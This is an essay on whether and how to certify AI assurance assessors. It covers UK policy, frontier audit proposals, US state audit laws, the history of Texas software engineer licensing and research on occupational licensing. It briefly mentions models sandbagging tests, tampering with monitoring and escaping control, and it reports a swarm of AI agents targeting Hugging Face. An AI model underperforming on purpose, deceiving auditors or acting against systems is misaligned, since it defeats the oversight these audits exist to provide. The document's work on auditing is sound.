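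| Option | What it vouches for | The government's doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | A person's skills and qualifications | The boundaries of the profession are unclear, and it would need good training courses |
| Process certification | A method, such as a test for bias | Firms combine methods differently for each client, and best practice is still changing |
| Accreditation | A firm that tests, inspects or certifies | Services vary too much for general requirements, and there are few standards to accredit against |

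It decided that the first had the most potential in the near term. Qualified staff would give customers a reason to trust a firm, and a recognised route into the work would help firms recruit, which small ones find especially hard. There was also a recent example to follow in the UK Cyber Security Council, which has written a general standard of competence for people in cybersecurity and recognises separate specialisms within it.

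But one of the government's objections to certifying processes also applies to certifying people. It warned that a process certificate might suggest a consensus that does not exist. An exam for assessors could do the same, because someone has to decide which methods are correct. Peer review for a register would need less agreement.

The government partly accepts this. It said setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature", and wanted a code of ethics and a skills framework first. Certification or registration would come later and could start with AI auditing, which it considers relatively mature.

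### The certificates that already exist

Professional bodies already offer certificates in AI auditing and related subjects. ISACA, an international association of IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025 for people who already hold an audit credential. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, offers a certificate in AI governance, and BCS has a foundation certificate in building AI ethically.

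The government found it hard to tell how good such certificates are, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS. UKAS has therefore not checked whether the issuers assess people fairly and reassess them when they should. The certificates can still be useful, but a client who sees one on a CV has to look up the syllabus and decide what it proves.

The government and the Alan Turing Institute also studied what AI auditors need to know. Technical assessors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems, while governance auditors rely more on skills such as leadership and strategy. All of them need to understand risks, law, ethics and the sector they work in, and to judge a system's wider effects on society. Firms mostly train their auditors in-house, because courses are expensive and have little practical use. So in practice, employers judge the competence of most AI assessors, without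 any equivalent of the IET's criteria.

### The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium

The government launched a consortium in June 2026 to write the missing documents. The technology department convened it for an initial year, and BCS leads it, with Emma McGuigan as chair. The other founding members are:

- UKAS
- the British Standards Institution (BSI)
- the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which is responsible for measurement standards
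- the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute that studies AI and society
- the Chartered Quality Institute
- two independent experts, Adam Leon Smith and Dame Wendy Hall

Industry has a separate advisory group led by techUK, a trade association. BCS describes five workstreams, each with something to produce in the first year:

1. **Skills.** A framework of the skills and competencies that AI assurance professionals need, drawing on neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity and internal audit.
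2. **Ethics and registration.** A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering people who follow it.
3. **Information access.** A statement of what assessors need to see for different kinds of work.
4. **Data standards.** Recommendations on which standards to adopt, and on making the framework work abroad.
5. **The profession.** Recommendations on growth and on whether to certify people, register them or both.

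The third workstream may be as important as the first. Developers worried about confidentiality often withhold training data or internal documents, and even a skilled assessor can't do much with only a summary. The Cambrian assessor never saw a full independent assessment of the French product because none existed. An AI assessor may be unable to see documents that do exist because the developer withholds them.

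The consortium does not appear to have published any of these outputs by early December 2026. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described work on the code, the skills framework and the information map as under way, and listed the lack of an agreed competency framework among the industry's problems. On 30 November, Buckley's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) still described the consortium as working on the profession. The consortium isn't late, since its first year has about six months left.

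In July 2026 a new prime minister abolished the technology department, which could have disrupted this work. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), which does not mention AI assurance. But Penketh reports in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that Kanishka Narayan, the minister who had announced the consortium, became Minister of State for AI and now attends cabinet. That probably helped the work continue. When the consortium's first year ends, some part of government will still have to decide whether to support a register.

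### Accrediting firms that audit AI management

Firms that audit and certify AI management systems already have an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to govern the AI it builds or buys. The organisation follows a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and when the roadmap came out, UKAS was piloting accreditation for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

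ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements about AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Under these standards, a certification body must define what its auditors need to know and check that they know it. The same applies to the staff who plan audits and those who decide whether to grant a certificate. For AI, this knowledge includes how organisations develop and use AI systems, the risks these systems create, and how to assess their effects on people. Members of an audit team can pool their knowledge and bring in technical experts.

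Auditors do not need a personal certificate for this work. Their employer judges their competence, and an accreditor checks how the employer does so, much as CASS does in functional safety. This is a reasonable compromise in a new field because certification bodies can update their criteria without waiting for an examination board.

But the certificate covers only the management system. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, obtained one in January 2025. Customers can conclude from it that the company has procedures for managing AI risks and that an outside auditor has looked at them, but not that a particular model would refuse to help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor could meet ISO/IEC 42006 without knowing how to test for that.

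### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) addresses those tests directly. It proposes that independent auditors verify frontier developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have secure access to non-public information and would examine deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

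The paper recommends that auditors assess the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one part of it and wrong about the overall risk, which the paper calls an "abstraction error". A company may control its public chatbot well but give an internal model much broader permissions. It may also protect the public interface but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a thief could copy them and run the model without its safeguards. The Cambrian assessor made a similar mistake by accepting comments on a whole French system as evidence about one component.

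Audits would come in four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors work from | What they could still miss | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal information and the company's own statements | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already possible in January 2026 |
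| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Internal documents, interviews with staff, and repeats of some of the company's own tests | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to the models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
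| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels depended on large investments starting soon. The authors want all audits of frontier AI to reach at least AAL-1, and those of the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

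An assessor would need different skills at each level. Someone doing an AAL-1 audit has to run tests well and notice glaring gaps in the documents, but takes most of what the company says on trust. An AAL-2 auditor verifies most or all of the company's safety case and looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. At the top two levels, auditors have to find things the company may be trying to hide. Someone who is excellent at AAL-1 audits might be poor at this, so a certificate would have to specify the level as well as the subject.

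Each report would state its level, so readers would know how much the auditor had taken on trust. It should also list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and those conclusions should lapse when an assumption stops being true. A developer might switch on a new tool or loosen a filter a week after the audit, and the old result might no longer apply. In railway signalling, by contrast, an assessor's conclusion might hold for years if nobody modifies the equipment.

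### Who would do the audits, and who would check them

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. Some audits also need specialists in fields such as biological weapons. Since few organisations have all this expertise, a lead auditor would hire subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. The Independent Safety Assurance Working Group reached a similar conclusion for complex engineering systems.

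The authors propose an accreditation programme to establish who has these skills. Its basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. People could then earn endorsements in specialisms such as capability evaluation, biosecurity or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). A firm could earn accreditation through its credentialed staff and quality management. People without accreditation could still do limited tasks such as technical analysis. The authors also hope to draw on academics, who already have many of the technical skills, by training them further through the programme.

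So the proposal that starts with firms also depends on someone certifying individuals. It lists the specialisms but not what a candidate would have to do to earn an endorsement in each. Those requirements may be fairly easy to set for cybersecurity, which has an established industry of testers, but will be much harder to set for alignment, where researchers still disagree about which evidence should reassure anyone.

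The authors want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The United States created the PCAOB after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, and it inspects the firms that audit publicly listed companies. The AI version would be a private non-profit body, so it could pay more than a government can, but a government would approve its standards. It could accredit auditors, fine them and withdraw their accreditation. Several governments might jointly appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

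The most promising part of this plan is its quality checks. The body could give a second auditor the same access as the first and have them repeat the audit. Under the plan, outside watchdogs would also measure whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions. This would test judgement much more directly than an annual audit of an institution's paperwork. Two auditors who agree might share a blind spot, but frequent disagreement would show clients that an audit's result depends too much on who does it.

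A body with these powers would probably need new laws. Until then, the proposal relies on pressure from customers, investors and insurers, and on voluntary standards such as AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum recommends for contracts between developers and evaluators. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer.

Independence will be difficult because there are few experts, and many own shares in the companies they would assess. The authors would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company under audit and require everyone else involved to disclose theirs. If a long waiting period would exclude too many people, recent employees of a developer could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. The authors also dislike companies choosing and paying their own auditors, a practice Hackitt's panel criticised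 in building control. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

Several of them also have an interest in the outcome, because they work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which assess AI models and could gain from compulsory audits. It would be strange to leave them out, since hardly anyone else has done this work, but their interest is a good reason to let outsiders decide how demanding the accreditation should be.

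### What current rules ask of outside evaluators

The European Union comes closest to naming a qualification. Developers who sign its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to testing by adequately qualified independent evaluators as well as by their own staff. *AI Audits*, a memo that compares the Code with American bills, notes that the Code also covers independent security reviews.

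The Code gives examples of suitable qualifications for the teams that evaluate models:

- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- having designed an evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of applied work in a relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

These criteria are sensible, but they describe an evaluator's career and do not test judgement. The developer also decides whether an evaluator is good enough. It can go without outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or if it searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception allows for the shortage of qualified evaluators, but it also gives a developer less reason to search hard.

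Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires an independent audit of a developer's compliance, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). KPMG reports that California's law took effect in January 2026 and that New York's follows in January 2027. California does require large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislators had passed an audit requirement, but that it was dropped during months of negotiation with heavy industry involvement.

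Illinois was the first state to require audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and large developers will need an annual audit from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must be an independent third party. Legislators could not easily have required a recognised qualification in frontier auditing as well, because Brundage and colleagues had only proposed one in January 2026.

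The Illinois audit also has a narrower purpose than the one in their proposal. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps cause mass casualties or escapes its developer's control. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains that the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a careful auditor could confirm that a company had followed a weak framework. An accountant could do some of this work, such as checking that the right executive approved a release, but only someone who understands a required safety test can judge whether the company ran it properly.

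California went further in September 2026 with two laws on AI auditors. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. The other requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from carrying out "covered" AI audits from that date, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This restriction is the closest thing so far to a reserved function for AI assessors.

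How much work it reserves is less certain. A covered audit is one needed to comply with state law, and California's frontier law does not require an independent audit. The definition would probably exclude voluntary assessments of a developer's safety case and audits done to comply with Illinois law. Much also depends on what the agency asks applicants to prove. England's building inspectors need a certificate of competence to progress beyond trainee, but a register can also require only a completed form.

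The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because California would create its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

None of these American laws appears to require an outside evaluator to hold a particular certificate. For now, a developer looking for a qualified evaluator has the EU's examples and its own judgement to guide it.

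### Bank loans and frontier models

Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, has cited frontier AI in arguing for a profession. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a speech in which she described a July incident where about 700 OpenAI agents worked together to target Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. She compared AI assurance to medicine and engineering, where society introduced qualifications and codes after learning what happens without them.

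However, the profession that BCS is helping to build will mostly do other work. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists defence, finance, health, justice and education among the sectors that want independent checks. Buckley adds energy, water and transport, where most organisations buy AI rather than build it. An assessor in these fields might check whether a bank's lending model treats applicants fairly or whether a hospital monitors its diagnostic software. This work also requires competence, but someone who can assess the lending model may not know how to tell whether a frontier model is hiding what it can do.

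The consortium's founding members do not include a frontier developer, the AI Security Institute or a specialist evaluator of frontier models, though the consortium also has observers. The government has mostly tried to deal with highly capable systems in other ways. The roadmap promised £11 million for new methods of assuring them, and the AI Security Institute is working with NPL on a new Centre for AI Measurement. These efforts should give assessors better tests, but they will not show who is competent to use them.

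The consortium could add a frontier specialism later, as the Engineering Council did for higher-risk buildings after Grenfell. A general certificate with a specialist endorsement would closely resemble the tiers that Brundage and colleagues want, and the two schemes could share the cost of the basic tier. This would help because only a few companies build frontier models, so a separate scheme for their auditors might have a few hundred members at most.

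The general certificate will probably come first, though, and clients may then misread it as they misread "Chartered Engineer". A developer could hire a certified AI auditor who has worked only in banking and present the certificate as proof that its frontier audit was expert. The consortium could reduce this risk by stating in its skills framework that the general level does not cover frontier safety claims.

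Illinois developers will need an audit every year from January 2028. The consortium's first outputs are due around June 2027, and a certification scheme would take longer. Brundage and colleagues warn that requiring more audits than competent people can supply encourages corner-cutting, and England's shortage of building inspectors shows how slowly a workforce can grow. The first Illinois developers to need auditors will probably have to choose them by reviewing their past work and interviewing them carefully.

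## The argument that licensing can come too early

Some people would consider licensing AI assessors straight away worse than doing nothing, even though Illinois developers will have to choose auditors by their CVs and interviews. They argue that when experts still disagree about methods, a licence will probably test knowledge that has little to do with good work, tie people to methods the field is about to abandon, and exclude able people who learned the job another way. The public would then trust licence holders more than it should.

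Americans have already argued about whether it was too early to license software engineers. The precedent is useful because both sides published their reasons and one state went ahead with licensing.

### Texas goes first

Since 1937, Texas has required anyone who uses "engineer" as a professional title to be licensed as a Professional Engineer (PE). In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a discipline in which it would issue licences. *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* (Speed, 1999), by the Board's former director, explains that the title had become so common that the existing restrictions could have harmed business. The Board therefore wanted an easier route to a licence.

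Getting licensed was still hard. There was no national exam in software engineering, so applicants needed a suitable degree, at least 16 years of experience (12 with an accredited engineering degree) and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers.

But most software engineers did not need a licence. Texas has an "industrial exemption" for engineers who work only for their full-time employer, on its own facilities or the products it makes. They must not call themselves engineers outside the company or offer engineering services to anyone else. So a freelance consultant who worked on a pacemaker's software would have needed a licence, but the manufacturer's own programmers would not.

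### A body of knowledge that left out safety

Two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, had been working since 1993 to establish software engineering as a profession. In *Taking the Lead in Licensing Software Engineers*, Bagert (1999) reported that the societies had agreed to help write the first licensing exams. They hoped to base the exam syllabus on another of their projects, the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK).

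SWEBOK included only "generally accepted" knowledge, defined as established, traditional practices that many organisations recommend. It left out practices that suit only certain types of software, and new ones that only some organisations had tried. This excluded much of what people need to know to build safety-critical systems, such as how to engineer real-time software. *So-Called Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)* (Ray, 2003) quotes an ACM task force's conclusion that SWEBOK "dangerously excludes the most important knowledge required to build these systems". An engineer could therefore have mastered all of SWEBOK and still been unfit to build the safety-critical systems that had prompted calls for licensing.

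SWEBOK's rule also favoured older methods. In test-driven development, programmers write a test before the code that has to pass it. Cem Kaner, a lawyer and professor of software engineering who had served on one of the ACM's panels, considered this the most important advance in testing for 30 years. *SWEBOK Problems, Part 2*, his review of the 2003 draft, reports that under the draft, programmers were expected to start testing individual units only once the coding was "quite mature". A candidate who used the newer method could have lost marks for describing it.

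Kaner was even more worried about the courts. In *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"*, he argued that if examiners used SWEBOK, courts would treat its practices as the standard of good work in malpractice cases. An engineer who followed those practices would have a defence, but one who used a better method that conflicted with them would risk harsh criticism. Licensing could therefore hold the field back by discouraging better methods, even if it didn't ban them.

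He also doubted that SWEBOK represented a consensus. About 500 people helped develop it, but only 340 voted on the draft, and just over 300 of them supported it. Some of the supporters sold exam training, or consulting that depended on heavy documentation.

The latest version of SWEBOK has 18 knowledge areas. According to IEEE's *Software Engineering Body of Knowledge (SWEBOK)*, several of them now include agile methods, the family that includes test-driven development. So a field can correct its body of knowledge, but this version came out in 2024, more than twenty years after Kaner's complaint.

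### Why the ACM withdrew

The ACM's Council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing software engineers "at this time", and the ACM stopped helping with the Texas exam. *Not Now, Not Like This*, a viewpoint in the ACM's magazine, explains why. The Texas Board's representatives had told an advisory panel that they wanted to license software engineers to protect the public. The panel concluded that nobody knew how to create a test showing that the people who passed it would write safe programs or could tell whether a design was sound. A structural engineer can check a design against a building code, but there was no such code for programs.

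Some panel members thought states would license software engineers anyway, so the ACM might as well help them do it properly. Most thought the ACM's involvement would "lull people into thinking we do know how to assure the public safety". On this view, a respected sponsor makes a bad licence more dangerous because more people trust it.

The ACM kept working on SWEBOK for another year while two task forces studied SWEBOK and safety-critical software. It left the joint committee in June 2000 because its Council thought the committee had become too concerned with licensing.

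### Knight and Leveson on safety-critical software

*Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) reports an ACM task force's unanimous conclusion that requiring software engineers who work on safety-critical systems to become licensed Professional Engineers would be neither practical nor effective. These engineers work on systems such as aircraft and medical devices, so the case for licensing them is presumably stronger than for other software engineers. John Knight and Nancy Leveson chaired the task force, whose members included an expert in certifying aircraft software and an executive from a company that makes medical implants. The task force met regulators, examiners and supporters of licensing.

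PE candidates first had to pass an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, which covered subjects such as chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Computer science students rarely study these, and many competent software engineers have no computer science degree.

The second exam tests the candidate's own discipline. After legal challenges from candidates who had lost marks on subjectively graded questions, the examiners used only multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer and the rest demonstrably wrong. Knight and Leveson doubted that anyone could test skill in safety-critical software this way. The Cambrian assessor's decision to close an observation would make a poor exam question for the same reason.

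The pass mark was another problem. A strict exam would keep many people out of a field that was already short of staff, as England later found with building inspectors. The examiners aimed for "minimal competence" instead, but Knight and Leveson expected an exam at that level to have little effect on safety.

A licence could also remain valid after the holder's knowledge was out of date. The examiners typically took three years to update an exam, and most states issued licences for life, so someone who had graduated in 1970 and learned nothing since could still hold one. Frontier developers can release several generations of models in three years, so an exam updated on that schedule would suit AI assessors even less.

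These are good reasons to reject the PE licence for software, but weaker reasons to reject all licensing. Railway signalling licences avoid several of these problems because each covers one kind of work, expires, and depends partly on watching people do the job. The ACM task force even recommended "competency within specific application domains and job responsibilities" as one way to protect the public.

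A redesigned licence would still lack an agreed body of knowledge, though. Knight and Leveson noted that researchers had done relatively little scientific evaluation of software engineering techniques, so it would be hard to agree on what to include. A workplace assessor would have the same difficulty as an examiner.

They also pointed out that nearly everyone who wrote safety-critical software worked for a company or the government and would have been exempt. In AI, an exemption like the one in Texas would cover assessors on the developer's own staff but not outside evaluators, who sell a service to the developer.

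### Why others wanted to go ahead

Frailey (1999), in *Licensing Software Engineers*, thought many of the objections to licensing amounted to a complaint that it guaranteed nothing. Degrees and proofs of program correctness guarantee nothing either, but people still value them. Medical licences do not prevent all bad surgery, but they make it less likely.

Frailey is right that a licence need not be perfect, but it must improve the odds enough to justify its costs. He offered no figures for the improvement or the costs.

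He also thought that licensing would make software engineers define and organise their field, so waiting for the field to mature first might mean waiting too long. The ACM's panel disagreed about this, among other questions. Some members hoped that licensing would help the field mature, but the Council decided that the possible harm was greater.

Both sides worried about who would write the rules. According to Bagert (2002), in *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers*, the Texas Board originally saw software engineering as a branch of electrical engineering. Bagert joined a committee of software experts that advised the Board, and the Board adopted a definition of the field that did not depend on any one application. After the ACM withdrew, it could not influence the rules in this way.

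Phil Laplante wrote against licensing software engineers in 2005 but changed his mind, and he later chaired the committee that wrote the national exam. In *Licensing Professional Software Engineers* (2014), he attributed the change to conversations with Frailey and Bagert and to a history of US medical licensing, which had gone through similar disputes. He also defended the fundamentals exam, arguing that thermodynamics can matter to someone who writes software for a power station and that candidates could learn the unfamiliar topics in a review course.

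David Parnas, a computer scientist who has long argued for licensing, agrees with the critics about bodies of knowledge. In *Software Engineering*, Parnas (2021) thinks efforts to write one for software seem doomed because there is too much to include, it changes too fast, and much of it concerns particular tools. He would instead base a licence on capabilities, such as applying a small set of lasting principles to a new design.

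This is a good answer to Kaner, because being able to work out how a program might fail should remain useful after today's testing methods are replaced. However, Parnas acknowledges that software engineers have not agreed on the list of capabilities either, and a multiple-choice exam would be a poor way to test those capabilities.

He also argues that a licence achieves almost nothing unless the law reserves some work for licence holders. The history of the software licence supports this.

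### A licence few people needed

By May 2002, four years after the Board's decision, 44 people held current Texas licences with software engineering as their specialty. Bagert had met about three-quarters of them and thought highly of them. He knew of no evidence that licensing had driven companies away, as opponents had warned it would.

Kennedy and Vardi, two professors at Rice University in Houston, had feared that accreditation would stifle computer science courses and that Texas would prevent leading researchers from working as consultants. In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002), they report that licensing had instead had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it, though they had renamed their software engineering course "software construction".

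Texas stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone in 2006, after which applicants had to take an exam in another discipline. The IEEE Computer Society and the Texas Board joined two other engineering bodies to promote a national exam in software engineering. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which provides exams for the state licensing boards, approved the exam's development after ten boards wrote in support, as C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reported.

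The examiners wrote a licensing exam without waiting for everyone to agree about SWEBOK. In *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (2012), Laplante and two colleagues describe how they used a survey of practitioners to decide what to test. So it is possible to write an exam for an unsettled field, though a survey cannot show that people who pass will do better work.

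Twelve people took the first exam in April 2013, and six passed. IEEE-USA InSight reported 18 candidates in April 2015, compared with 1,464 for the electrical and computer engineering exams.

NCEES counted 81 candidates for the software engineering PE exam in the five annual sittings from 2013 to 2017. Its policy is to review any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 its board decided to end the software exam after April 2019. For the two sittings not included in the 81, NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) gives 17 approved candidates in April 2018, and the Texas Board of Professional Engineers' *Texas Principles and Practice of Engineering Examination by Discipline* lists eight people in Texas in April 2019, of whom four passed and three failed. The total for all seven sittings was therefore probably a little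 over 100.

Tim Miller, the director of exam services at NCEES, gave NSPE two reasons for the low numbers. He said that software engineering graduates who skipped the fundamentals exam would probably not take the software exam either, and that it was hard to attract candidates if state boards did not regulate the profession. Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's committee on licensure, also blamed the fundamentals exam, because many competent software engineers did not have the background for it. Knight and Leveson had predicted this problem before the software exam existed.

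Laplante wrote in 2014 that 40 states already required licences for certain software engineers, but he expected only a very small percentage to need one. Most people had no reason to take the exam, since the law did not require their employers to hire licensed engineers. In a sidebar to Speed's article, the consultant Trevor Burridge similarly reported that software engineers in Britain had been able to become Chartered Engineers for almost a decade, but few bothered because employers did not ask for it.

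A lack of candidates does not prove that a field is too young to examine. NCEES had also ended its exams in aeronautical, manufacturing and ceramic engineering, even though aeronautical engineers had been designing aircraft for about a century. The lack of candidates also does not show whether licensed software engineers would have judged better than unlicensed ones, and nobody appears to have compared their work.

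Texas did not properly test the opponents' main predictions either. Hardly anyone needed the licence, so it could not lock in the field's methods or shut many people out. A compulsory licence for AI assessors could do both, so the lack of harm in Texas is no reason to assume that one would be harmless.

### The cost of waiting

People continue to rely on software engineers and assessors while experts argue about licensing. Parnas notes that an employer or customer usually has to judge a software developer's competence without a licensing authority's help. The ACM worried that the public would trust a licence too much, but a client can also put too much trust in a confident consultant with an impressive CV. An imperfect licence might still be a better guide than the consultant's confidence and CV.

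Parnas gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of what bad software can do. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing hundreds of people, and investigators and critics blamed the software's design. This is weak evidence for licensing, because Parnas does not show that licensed engineers would have designed the software differently. But the US aviation regulator had approved the aircraft, so government oversight, one of the alternatives to licensing that Knight and Leveson suggested, did not prevent the crashes.

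It is also easy to keep saying that it is too early for licensing. In 1999 the ACM promised to support research, a core body of knowledge and standards of practice, but its Council did not say how to tell when the field was ready for licensing. The ACM withdrew from SWEBOK a year later, for good reasons, and the United States has since introduced and abandoned a national exam. Fire engineering in England had a competence framework in 1980 but no authoritative statement until 2025.

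The same debate has begun over AI. Schneier's *Licensing AI Engineers* quotes a law journal article that proposes licences for people who build commercial AI products. The article also calls for AI engineers to work together on technical standards for each domain, which resembles Frailey's hope that licensing would make software engineers organise their field. These licences would cover AI builders, but the same argument could apply to assessors.

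Legislators can avoid some of the software licence's faults, such as an irrelevant first exam and licences that last for life, but they cannot make researchers agree on which evidence shows that a model is safe. This disagreement is a good reason to delay a compulsory exam only if someone is working to resolve it and has said what would be enough to end the delay. The UK government also thinks it may be premature to regulate AI assessors, but it has at least asked for a skills framework within a year.

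## Whether credentials improve safety judgements

Nobody compared the work of licensed and unlicensed software engineers in Texas, so both sides had to argue from predictions. Researchers have measured the effects of licensing in other occupations, and their results range from fewer deaths to higher prices with no visible benefit. Very little of this research concerns people who judge safety.

Clients and legislators need different evidence. A client choosing between two assessors only needs to know whether registered assessors tend to be better. It doesn't matter whether registration improved them or good assessors were more likely to register. But a legislator who wants to make registration compulsory needs to know whether the requirement itself would improve the work. The best way to find out is to compare places or periods with different rules.

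### Midwives and maternal deaths

The best evidence that a licence can save lives comes from American midwives. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began requiring midwives to be licensed, at different times. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared how maternal deaths changed in states with and without these laws, and found that licensing reduced deaths from pregnancy and childbirth by 7–8%. States averaged 648 such deaths per 100,000 live births over the period, so the reduction was about 45 to 50 per 100,000.

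The period suits this kind of study because most women gave birth at home, with one doctor or midwife responsible for them. In a modern hospital, many licensed people affect the outcome, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one group's licence.

The researchers also checked whether something else could explain the fall. Maternal deaths had not begun to drop before the laws took effect. General improvements in hygiene would also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, but licensing had no measurable effect on either.

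The licences were often easy to get. Mississippi had no exam and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, while California required them to graduate from a school of midwifery and pass an exam. In eight of the 18 states with data from before and after the law, midwives only needed basic instruction from a nurse or health officer. Even these undemanding licences reduced deaths by about 5%. The estimated fall was larger in states that required midwives to attend a midwifery school, but the difference could have been due to chance.

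Midwives learned to keep everything clean, interfere as little as possible and call a doctor if there were complications. Deaths from childbed fever, an infection that caused more than a third of maternal deaths, fell by about 8%. The midwifery laws did not measurably reduce the number of women who told the census they were midwives, though the census probably missed many untrained women who helped their neighbours.

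But the same history suggests that a licence does little good if the profession's normal practice is dangerous. Most states already licensed doctors by 1900, and studies from the time found that mothers died more often when a doctor attended them than when a trained midwife did. Doctors may have been called to more difficult births, but they also overused forceps and carried infections from their other patients. Kaner had a similar worry about examining software engineers on outdated methods.

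### Home repairs and other licensed work

Studies of modern occupations are less encouraging. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024) studied transactions on a large website where people hire professionals for home improvements. Customers responded more to a professional's reviews than to the website's confirmation that the professional had a licence. Across states, stricter licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more demand or more satisfied customers.

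Customer satisfaction is a poor measure of the harm that safety rules are supposed to prevent. Customers can tell whether an electrician arrived on time and whether the lights work, but they are much less likely to notice bad wiring behind a wall, which might not cause a fire for years.

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) covers a much wider range of jobs. It uses a national survey to find occupations that some states license and others do not, such as opticians, security guards and dental assistants. It estimates that when a state goes from licensing nobody in an occupation to licensing everybody, average wages rise by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but employment falls by 29%.

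From these changes, they estimated that licensing reduced the value that workers and customers get from the occupation by about 12%, with workers bearing about 70% of the loss. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, which suggests that they expected better work, but this offset only about 80% of the increase in prices. Workers earned more but had to spend time qualifying.

| Study | Comparison | Result | Measure of quality |
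|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | States before and after they licensed midwives | 7–8% fewer maternal deaths | Deaths |
| Farronato and colleagues | Home services in states with stricter and looser rules | Higher prices, no increase in satisfaction | Customers' demand and satisfaction |
| Kleiner and Soltas | Occupations that only some states license | 12% loss of value | What customers would pay |

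### Why the results differ, and what they mean for assessors

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Kleiner and Soltas infer quality from what customers will pay, so they must assume that customers understand what they are buying and that nobody else gets hurt. They acknowledge that this may be wrong for construction, where an accident could injure passers-by. They also say that their main results do not apply to doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses. When they extended their estimates to occupations like these, licensing appeared to do more good than harm.

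The fee clients will pay would be an especially bad measure of a safety assessor's quality. Clients want their projects approved, and might pay more for an assessor who asks fewer questions. The passengers or residents who would benefit from a stricter assessor don't pay for the assessment.

The effect of regulation also depends on how much already exists. Midwives went from no regulation to some, and the first lessons in hygiene probably prevented the deaths that were easiest to prevent. Tightening an existing rule may achieve much less. Kleiner and Kudrle, cited by Anderson and colleagues, found that US Air Force recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than other recruits. There was some evidence that basic dental work cost more in the stricter states.

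Safety assessors resemble the midwives in some ways. The people at risk cannot easily judge the work, a mistake can kill, and in many fields anyone may do the job. These similarities suggest that a basic requirement, such as knowing what a safety case should contain, would bring some benefit. They give much less reason to expect a benefit from a long, difficult exam, because the easy midwifery licences seem to have achieved much of what the difficult ones did.

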